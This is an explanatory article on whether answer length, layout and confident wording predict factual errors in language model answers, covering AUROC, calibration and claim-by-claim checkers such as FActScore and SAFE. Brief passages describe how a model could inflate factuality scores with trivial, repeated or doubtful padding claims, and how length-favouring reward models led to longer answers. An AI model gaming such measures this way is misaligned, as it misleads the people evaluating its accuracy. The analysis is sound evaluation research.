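# Whether answer length and stylistic polish predict factual error in language model outputs

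## What is being predicted, and from which features

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them to look up facts, draft reports and summarise documents. Some of their answers contain false statements, which often read as smoothly as the true ones. A reader who cannot check every fact tends to judge an answer by how long it is, how tidy it looks and how sure it sounds.

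A surface feature of an answer has diagnostic value to the extent that it separates wrong answers from right ones. Such a feature could help a patient decide whether to trust a single answer about a medicine. It could also help a company that has fifty thousand answers from a customer-service system, and enough staff to check five hundred, choose which ones to check. Whether length and style have diagnostic value is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first defining the features, what counts as an error and what "predicts" means.

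### Length, layout and confident register

Suppose someone asks who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, when, and for what. A model might answer:

> Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She won it for physics in 1903.

That answer holds three claims, a claim being one checkable statement (papers often say "atomic fact"). The same three claims can fill twice the space:

> Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She won the physics prize in 1903.

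Researchers measure an answer's length in words, characters or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes as units). Padding alone can lengthen an answer, but longer answers usually also contain more claims, and each additional claim could be wrong.

Layout is the visual arrangement of an answer. Here is the short answer again with a heading, a list and bold type:

> **First woman to win a Nobel Prize**
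> - **Name:** Marie Curie
> - **Subject:** physics
> - **Year:** 1903

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured layout by counting headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji. They used about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous answers. Long answers also tended to have more lists and bold text, so the effects of length and layout were hard to separate.

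Confident register is wording that presents a statement as certain. Compare these two:

> Marie Curie was definitely the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She certainly won it for physics, in 1903.

> I think Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She probably won it for physics, perhaps in 1903.

The second version uses hedges, which are words or phrases that mark a statement as uncertain. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that linguists treat a hedge as a signal of how committed a speaker is to the truth of a statement. The hedges don't change the checkable content, so "perhaps in 1911" would still be a false claim.

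Word lists are the simplest way to measure register. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges and "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly" as boosters. It skips any match with a negation in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster. But boosters are rare. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorted models' answers into hedged, qualified and assertive, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, while 75.3% carried no hedge. Most confident-sounding answers are plain statements without hedges, so the absence of hedges also counts as confident register. "Polish" refers to the surface qualities of an answer apart from its content: confident register, layout and fluency.

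### Which failings are factual errors

An answer about Curie can go wrong in several ways, and they do not all belong in the same count.

| Failing | Example | Factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "She won the physics prize in 1911." | Yes |
| Omission | No mention that she shared the prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | No |
| Unsupported claim | "She was at breakfast when the news came," with no source to settle it | Only if it is in fact false |
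| Reasoning mistake | "She worked in Paris, so she must have been the first." | Only if it leads to a false claim |

A factual error is a false claim. Omission is also a common failing. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted a sample of failures by 83 models on 35 benchmarks into 17 categories. "Missing required element" was the second most frequent and "factual error" the eleventh, though the benchmarks included much coding and other work where facts are not the main difficulty. Omission should be kept separate from error because a model can make fewer errors by leaving more out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model which states a single safe fact gets a perfect score for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Its factual recall is lower, because recall is the share of the facts a good answer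 should contain that the model includes.

Unsupported claims cause more trouble, because automatic checkers often cannot tell them from false ones. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by the retrieved evidence. "Not supported" was the largest group for every model and dataset tested, and "contradicted" was much smaller. Counting both groups as errors therefore gives a far higher error rate than counting contradictions alone. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited a widely used checker by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Error rates from such tools therefore tend to be too high, and a long answer full of obscure but true details may appear less accurate than it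 is.

Reasoning mistakes and false claims overlap but are not the same. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning, separates faulty inferences from claims that the sources do not support. An answer that subtracts Curie's birth year, 1867, from 1903 and gets 46 contains both an arithmetic error and a false claim about her age. The inference from Paris in the table is just as faulty, but its conclusion is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates conflict with world knowledge from conflict with the prompt. If a document wrongly dates the physics prize to 1911 and the user asks for a summary, "1903" is unfaithful to the document but correct. Abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for missing information, offers no candidate answer and so cannot contain a factual error.

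### Association, sorting and cause

A feature can "predict" error in three senses. It can be associated with error, appearing more often in wrong answers than in right ones. It can be useful for ranking, so that sorting answers by it puts most of the wrong ones near the top. Or it can cause error, so that changing it would change the error rate. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) makes much the same distinction between description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would have happened had the world been different. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, call such tasks mathematically distinct. Success at one does not guarantee success at another.

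In *Wrong with Confidence*, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. In the study's regression, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size (p = 0.0002).

The usual measure of how well a score sorts wrong answers from right ones is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. If length is the risk score, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer is longer than a random right one.

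| Answer | Length in words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | right |
| B | 60 | right |
| C | 90 | wrong |
| D | 120 | right |
| E | 200 | wrong |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. E is longer than all three right answers, which gives three correctly ordered pairs. C is longer than A and B but shorter than D, which gives two more. Length orders five pairs out of six correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair:

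$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

where $s$ is the risk score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value well below 0.5 would mean that short answers were the risky ones.

Suppose we draw one wrong and one right answer at random from the study and use hedging to guess which is wrong. By the percentages above, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer has one in about 8%. In the remaining 70%, both or neither have a hedge, so the feature is no better than a coin toss. This gives an AUROC of 0.57, and the study's own three-level coding scored 0.56. Hedging is therefore clearly associated with error but very weak at separating wrong answers from right ones. The same problem had already come up in medicine. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, Jakobsdottir,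 Gorin and colleagues (2009) calculated that a yes-or-no genetic marker with an odds ratio of 10, set to detect 80% of people with a disease, would also flag 29% of those without it.

An AUROC also depends on how correctness is judged. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers with several automatic measures of correctness. Length appeared to be a competitive predictor of error when the measure compared an answer's wording with a reference text, but it ranked last when another language model judged correctness. Some of the wording-based measures favour short answers, so part of length's apparent success came from the grading.

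A feature can predict errors without causing them. *U-Space* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before its answer, alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69. Someone could use trace length to choose which answers to double-check. But shortening the traces would not necessarily reduce errors, because question difficulty may be a confounder, both lengthening the trace and making a wrong answer more likely.

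### Calibration and base rates

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every length in the table by ten would leave it at 0.83. A person who has to act on a probability also needs calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example in which 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should turn out to have the condition. They also compare two British models of heart risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold, one would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

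A well-calibrated system can also be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. If 44% of the answers in a collection are wrong, a system that gives every answer a 44% risk of error is correct on average but doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. For this reason, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets calibration error together with AUROC. Calibration also applies to words that express confidence. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence conveyed by a phrase such as "probably" as the accuracy of the answers that contain it, for a given model and set of questions. If that accuracy were 70% on one set and 40% on another, a reader could not tell from the word alone how likely an answer was to be correct.

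One reason for such shifts is the base rate, here the share of all answers that are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but the study's figures imply that about 44% of all attempted answers were wrong. Suppose the same model faced easier questions and got 5% of them wrong, while hedging the same share of its wrong answers and the same share of its right answers as before. Only about 10% of its hedged answers would then be wrong, though the AUROC would be unchanged. Jakobsdottir and colleagues show the same effect with a genetic test for an eye disease. The test has an AUROC of 0.79, and the share of flagged people who have the disease is 30% in a population where 15% have it and 3% in one where 1.5% do.

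### How a model comes to write as it does

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from 2024, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, online gambling and plant breeding. Developers next tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. The following stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark which is better, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments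 as a single score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other tuning, answered the same prompt in two sentences, giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

When someone asks a question, the finished model again produces probabilities one token at a time, and a decoding rule uses them to pick each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce a short correct answer one time and a long wrong one the next. Pretraining, human rating and decoding don't routinely check claims against the world. Pretraining favours text like that in the collection, and human ratings favour what raters liked, which, as Lambert notes, often includes length. Developers now add training in which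 a program verifies the result, but that needs tasks with a checkable outcome, such as mathematics problems.

### What "breaking the link" can mean

Proposals to break the link between polish and apparent correctness can have different aims. One aim is to reduce errors at a given length, so that a 300-word answer that would have contained four false claims contains one. The answer's style may not change, and the remaining false claim may sound just as confident. Length must be held fixed because a model can also make fewer errors by writing less. When Amatya and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods for improving factuality, the method with the highest factual precision on biographies shortened them to a single sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average.

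Another aim is to make style track accuracy, so that an answer sounds doubtful where it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an ideal version, in which the experimenters knew which of an AI partner's turns were wrong and hedged only those. The AI made as many mistakes as before, but people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty worked less well. Of the 42 turns hedged this way, 13 were correct, and acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

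The remaining aim is to stop training and evaluation from rewarding style that is unrelated to accuracy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that one of its reward models learned from data that favoured longer answers, and that reinforcement learning against this model produced answers much longer than those in the data. Removing the reward for style would not correct factual errors, but it would remove one incentive to make wrong answers look good. Deciding which style is unrelated to accuracy is difficult. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a longer answer may also be more complete, so removing all credit for length can also remove credit for content.

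## Counting errors in answers of different lengths

Suppose a model gets each claim right with probability 0.95, independently of every other claim. Its factual precision is then 95% however much it writes. Its any-error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, rises steeply with length, because an answer of $n$ claims is free of error only if all $n$ are right:

$$\text{any-error rate} = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

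| Claims in the answer | Factual precision | Expected false claims | Any-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 64% |
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 | 92% |

A researcher who marks whole answers right or wrong would report that long answers are far less reliable, while one who marks individual claims would report that length makes no difference. Both would be correct. AUROC also depends on whether answers or claims are marked. If half the answers in a collection have 10 claims and half have 50, answer length predicts which answers contain an error with an AUROC of 0.79, but it predicts which claims are false with an AUROC of only 0.5, no better than chance.

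Real errors may not be independent. A model might mistake its subject for a namesake in 5% of its answers, get every claim in those answers wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its factual precision would again be 95%, but its any-error rate would be 5% at every length. If its errors were instead spread as evenly as possible, every 50-claim answer would contain two or three, and the any-error rate at that length would be 100%. Researchers who need the any-error rate therefore have to measure it directly, because factual precision alone doesn't determine it.

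### Checking an answer claim by claim

Both measures need a verdict on every claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that most later tools follow. They chose claims over sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported claims. People did the first round of checking, on biographies of 183 people, at a cost of $4 per answer. In the automatic version a language model does most of the work. Take the sentence "She won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911." A full check runs like this:

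1. Split the answer. The sentence gives "She won the physics prize in 1903" and "She won the chemistry prize in 1911".
2. Make each claim self-contained. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "the physics prize" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Physics".
3. Search for evidence, in Wikipedia or on the web.
4. Judge. A language model reads the claim beside the evidence and marks it as supported or not.

The verdicts give the answer's factual precision, which FActScore averages over all answers, leaving out abstentions.

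The tools differ mainly in the middle steps. FActScore compares each claim with a Wikipedia page without rewriting it first, so a claim such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is judged without the film's name. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, rewrites the claims, drops those it classes as irrelevant and sends five Google queries for each of the rest. For their experiments on length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in BAFE, which uses fewer searches. BAFE checks each claim against a Wikipedia page first, then rewrites only the claims that fail and sends one Google query for each. It counts a claim as an error if it fails both checks.

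Zhao and colleagues compared the three tools with the majority verdict of three human annotators:

| Tool | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches did not always help. For the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, its searches kept returning the same snippet about "75 wins & 50 nominations", and it reached the wrong verdict.

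The comparison was narrow, covering 786 claims from only 18 answers, all biographies, and BAFE's own developers ran it. The gap between SAFE and BAFE is about 38 claims. The annotators could search the whole internet, while FActScore checks claims only against Wikipedia, so some of its disagreements with them reflect that difference in evidence. BAFE's design is also biased, because its second round can correct the first round's rejection of a true claim but not its acceptance of a false one.

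### Combining precision with recall

Since a model can raise its factual precision by leaving facts out, a fair comparison also needs recall. But as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain. The paper that introduced SAFE replaced the list with a number, $K$, the count of supported claims at which an answer earns full recall. (It also introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long factual answers.) If an answer makes $N$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, then

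$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 when $S$ is 0. Here is the formula applied to a short answer and a long one:

| | 19 right of 20 | 54 right of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| F1@K at K = 64 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| F1@K at K = 10 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The short answer scores higher at any $K$ up to 20, and the long one scores higher from 21 upwards. The ranking changes only because $K$, the amount a reader is assumed to want, has changed.

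A high $K$ also rewards padding with doubtful claims. When $S$ is below $K$, the formula reduces to $2S/(N+K)$, so one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the 20-claim answer at $K = 64$, that threshold is only 23%. Suppose the model added 40 more claims and got 12 of them right. The answer would then have 31 right claims out of 60, and its score would rise from 0.45 to 0.50. A low $K$ can also lift the score above the answer's precision. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a factual precision of 0.43 that scores 0.57 at $K = 7$.

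Researchers often take $K$ from the models they are testing. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set it to the median number of claims across all the models' answers, which ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact. Adding a few wordy models to the test would therefore raise the number of supported claims that every other model needs for full recall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and had an average score of 56.0, while a later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5, which they attribute to lower recall.

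Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle. They extract reference facts from pages retrieved for the question, then count how many of those facts the answer covers. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44% of the reference facts. GPT-4o-mini covered 43% with about 38 claims, and its precision was ten points higher. Under F1@K, any supported claim in those answers would count, however marginal. Comparing the answers with a reference list shows whether the extra claims covered anything important, but the list omits facts missing from the retrieved pages.

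### How the checker can create a length effect

Suppose every claim in two answers is true. The short answer makes 10 claims about central facts, and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of them because it can't find evidence. The long answer makes the same 10 claims and adds 40 obscure details, of which the checker wrongly rejects 15%. Measured precision is 98% for the short answer and about 88% for the long one, a difference caused entirely by the checker's errors.

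Missing reference pages can produce this pattern. A person's Wikipedia page gives a birthplace and profession but may not list every film or job. Among 30 claims marked unsupported, Min and colleagues found one about a man's work for the newspaper *Românul* that appeared on the newspaper's page but not on his. The evidence used for checking can affect measured precision more than the choice of model does. Jafari and colleagues checked biographies of 183 people against retrieved Wikipedia passages and measured factual precision between 6% and 14% for six models. Zhao and colleagues used the same list of people, with BAFE and GPT-4o, and got figures above 90%. The differences between the models are hardly large enough to explain that gap. BAFE's web search makes missing pages less of a problem, though its developers say it may still lack specialist sources such as journal articles.

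Uncheckable filler lowers an answer's measured precision, and trivial or repeated claims raise it. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better", which no search could settle, and "3.2 is a number", which is trivially true. It also turned one description of Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." *Core* (2024) points out that a model could exploit the measure by adding trivial or repeated claims, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, extracts only verifiable claims. When three annotators compared its lists with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments.

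Some evaluations ask a language model to judge a whole answer instead of splitting it into claims, so the answer's length can directly affect the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, but the longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controlled for that by expanding answers without adding facts. Three of the judges still favoured the longer version, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, but cautioned against assuming the same for other tasks and instructions. All three papers concern preference between answers, not factual accuracy alone, but their results vary enough that a whole-answer judge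 is worth testing for length bias. One test, used in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), is to add stock phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries and see whether the scores change. A checker that judges one claim at a time avoids this particular problem because it has no information about the answer's length.

Errors in the correctness labels do the most damage when they correlate with answer length. Santilli and colleagues proved that label errors unrelated to a risk score add noise, which at worst pulls its AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that correlate with the score bias the result in a consistent direction. In the previous section's table of five answers, length has an AUROC of 0.83. A single grading mistake would raise it to 1 if the grader marked the correct 120-word answer as wrong, or lower it to 0.5 if the grader did the same to the correct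 40-word answer.

ROUGE-L F1, one of the wording-based measures that Santilli and colleagues tested, lowers a correct answer's score for extra words, so it marks long answers wrong too often. Some measures of a model's uncertainty also depend on length, because multiplying together the probabilities of all the tokens gives a smaller number for a longer answer, whatever its content. When both measures are biased against long answers, the uncertainty measure looks better at finding errors than it is. On 450 answers labeled by people, language-model judges agreed best with the human labels and showed the least length bias. Those were short answers to questions with one correct answer, where a judge has a reference to compare with. For long answers, one option is to set tasks whose whole output has a single exact solution, as Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) did in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty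 in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, but few everyday questions have one.

### The checkers of 2026

Newer tools are better, but they extract very different numbers of claims from the same answer. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and a cheaper tool called FastFact 17. This difference alone can change the measured share of answers with at least one error. If a checker has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others, an error-free answer has an 85% chance of at least one false alarm when split into 94 claims and a 29% chance when split into 17.

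Wang and colleagues scored the tools by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences a tool accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE averaged 53.5%, VeriScore 64.5%, and their own ElementCheck, which checks simple sentences whole and breaks up only complicated ones, 64.8%. ElementCheck's average rose to 70.4% with a larger model. The scoring probably put SAFE at a disadvantage, because one rejected fragment was enough to fail a whole sentence and SAFE produces about three fragments per sentence.

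The same experiments show why plain agreement rates, like those in the BAFE comparison, can make a checker look better than it is. A stripped-down version of ElementCheck judged 79% of sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones, because most sentences were supported and it accepted nearly everything. Doubling the number of search results lowered the share caught to 11%. Rechecking the unresolved parts with a rewritten claim and a new search raised the share to 52%.

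On harder material, checkers tend to make the opposite error and reject supported claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on research reports written by AI agents, where the evidence for a claim may be scattered through several papers. SAFE was right 56% of the time and VeriScore 53%. Both tended to answer "unsupported" when their searches failed, and SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83% at a cost of $1.16 per claim, or $58 for a 50-claim answer. The benchmark may favour it somewhat, since earlier versions of the same tool helped to revise the labels. Relying on human labels alone would not have been safer, because specialists with PhD-level training, working alone in their own fields, were right about only 61% of the test claims whose answers the researchers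 already knew. Their accuracy rose to 91% when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successive checkers.

Checking claims one at a time can miss errors in how they fit together, even if every claim is judged correctly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Each claim is true of one of them, so FActScore gives the paragraph 100%, even though the person it describes never existed. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues more broadly that a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot represent order or grouping.

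A checker may accept too many false claims in one kind of text and reject too many true ones in another, so no single correction works for all texts. A study of length should have people re-check a sample of both accepted and rejected claims, separately for short and long answers. If the checker's error rates differ between short and long answers, part of any measured length effect comes from the checker, and the sample can be used to estimate how much.

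### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can someone use the whole answer without checking it? | Any-error rate, for answers with a similar number of claims |
| Are individual claims less reliable in long answers? | Factual precision, compared across lengths with the same checker |
| How much correcting will an editor have to do? | Number of false claims per answer |
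| Which model gives the more complete and accurate briefing? | Factual precision and factual recall against a reference list, or F1@K at several values of K |

A hospital that hands out medicine leaflets without checking them should care about the any-error rate, because one wrong dose can do harm even if every other claim is right. A journalist who will look up each fact before using it should care more about factual precision, which gives the chance that a given claim is true. A single F1@K score isn't enough to compare models, because the ranking may reverse at another $K$ and a low score can come from either errors or brevity. Min and colleagues recommend reporting factual precision together with the abstention rate and the average number of claims. In their test, ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined fewer than 1%, so the two precision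 scores covered different sets of people.

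## Testing whether accuracy falls as an answer gets longer

It is hard to measure the effect of length from ordinary answers, because long and short ones usually respond to different questions. A cleaner test keeps the question and the model fixed and varies only the requested length. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They kept the rest of the request the same and used greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. They then checked every claim with BAFE.

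### The same question at five lengths

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Between 100 and 500 words, the share of claims that failed the check rose by about 70% in the biographies, from 5.5% to 9.5%, and by about 60% in the descriptions, from 1.9% to 3.1%.

Those percentages average over the whole answer, so they understate how unreliable the extra text is. Suppose a 100-word biography contains $c$ claims and a 500-word one contains $5c$. The longer one then has $5c \times 0.905$ correct claims. Subtracting the $c \times 0.945$ correct claims of the short version leaves those in the other 400 words, and dividing by $4c$ gives their precision:

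$$\frac{5c \times 0.905 - c \times 0.945}{4c} = 0.895$$

About 10.5% of the claims added in the 500-word version are wrong, nearly twice the 5.5% in the 100-word version. This calculation assumes that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words. It also assumes that the longer biography contains the equivalent of the shorter one, with the same error rate, although GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch. If the longer version had more padding and only three times as many claims as the shorter one, 11.5% of the added claims would be wrong.

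The same arithmetic gives 89.9% for the second 100 words and 89.4% for the 300 words after that. Most of the decline therefore comes early, and accuracy then stays about the same.

For a reader deciding which answers to distrust, the number of claims matters more than the fall in precision. On the same assumptions, a 500-word biography has 8.6 times as many false claims as a 100-word one, because it has five times as many claims and each is 1.7 times as likely to be wrong. In an equal mix of claims from 100-word and 500-word biographies, using length to guess which were false would give an AUROC of only 0.57, the same as for hedging in *Wrong with Confidence*.

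Part of the decline may come from the checker, if the longer answers contain more obscure but true details that BAFE wrongly rejects.

### More errors in later sentences

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, examined where errors fall within an answer. They gave each sentence of a biography a relative position, so that the third sentence of six is at 50%, and grouped the sentences into fifths. Using human labels from Min and colleagues, they found that the share of unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies rose towards the end. They then used an automatic checker on six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of supported claims was highest at the start. For two Mistral models this share hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims still grew because the later parts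 contained more claims.

A biography usually opens with a birth date, a nationality and a profession, and gets to individual films or court appointments later. The later facts are harder to know and harder to check, so position and content are difficult to separate. Zhao and colleagues list three processes that could make later text worse:

- **Error propagation.** A false statement leads the model to write further false statements that fit it.
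- **Long context.** The more text the model has already written, the harder it is to stay accurate, even if all of that text is true.
- **Facts exhaustion.** The model begins with what it knows best and has to fall back on less certain details as it goes on.

Correcting the first mistake in an answer would help if that mistake causes later ones, but would do little if the model has run out of accurate information.

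### Whether early errors spread

Zhao and colleagues first wrote each biography as a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every claim that failed the check. They then measured whether a 1 at one position tended to go with a 1 at a position $k$ claims later:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} (e_i-p)(e_{i-k}-p)$$

Here $e_i$ is the value for claim $i$, $n$ is the number of claims in the biography, and $p$ is the average of these values, which is the share of claims that failed. This autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

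A correlation of 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims matters when errors are rare. If 9% of claims are wrong overall, a claim has about an 18% chance of being wrong when the one before it was wrong, and about 8% otherwise. Some of this correlation probably comes from the way the checker splits sentences into claims. If the model gets a film's title wrong, the checker can count two neighbouring claims as wrong, though the model has made only one mistake.

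The formula also compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it would miss an early mistake that raised the error rate evenly through everything that followed. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues can detect this effect. They took the first sentence of each biography, made a version with a false detail, and had GPT-4o continue from both. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

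| Factual precision | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false detail lowered the precision of the next sentence by half a point but did not harm the text as a whole. The continuations scored a little higher, possibly because they were slightly shorter, averaging 58.6 claims compared with 60.4.

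The altered sentences were still mostly true, since their precision fell by only 14 points, and few later facts depend on a birth date. A biography that began with the wrong profession, or with the life of a namesake, would give the model much more false information to build on. The experiment therefore shows that one small early error does little harm, but not that errors in general do not spread.

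### Whether a longer context does harm

To test the effect of context length separately, the same team asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career, always in about 200 words, and the team measured precision only there. If the length of the earlier text alone reduced precision, the career section should have become less precise as the first section grew.

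Accuracy changed little as the opening section got longer. After an early-life section, the career section's precision was 92.50% when the opening had 100 words and 92.26% when it had about 400. After a personal-life section, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%, as the opening grew from about 150 words to 450. These figures are averages over three runs. The openings spanned only a few hundred words, and the shortest had 100, so the test would miss any drop in accuracy that was complete by then.

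### Whether the model runs out of facts

The remaining experiment by Zhao and colleagues kept answer length fixed and varied how deeply each answer covered a topic. In one version, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, about 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, one for each order of the topics, with about 200 words on each topic. Both versions therefore had about 400 words on each topic in total.

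When the answers covered two topics instead of one, precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. In both cases the error rate fell by about a sixth. Total length can't explain the difference, because every answer was about equally long. The difference would be expected if a model has a limited number of reliable facts on each topic and uses up more of them in 400 words than in 200.

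One of their examples fits this account less well. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly gave the starting year as 2009. This error is hard to attribute to the model running out of facts, because it had already given a different date in the shorter answer.

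Tu and colleagues found some indirect evidence that models are less sure of claims they make later in an answer. They took supported claims from biographies ChatGPT had written, turned them into questions with proposed answers, and asked ChatGPT whether the answers were true. When they added a "none of the above" option, ChatGPT stopped endorsing many of the true claims, and did so more often for claims from later in a biography.

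A rough parallel comes from medicine, in a task where the source facts are known. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) studied models that rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic style. It reports that rewrites of the shortest replies, those under 200 characters, contained 45% to 90% more facts than the originals. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on short replies than on long ones. A Mistral model, for example, scored 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added material, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at all lengths, so expanding a short text doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

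### Five facts in one answer

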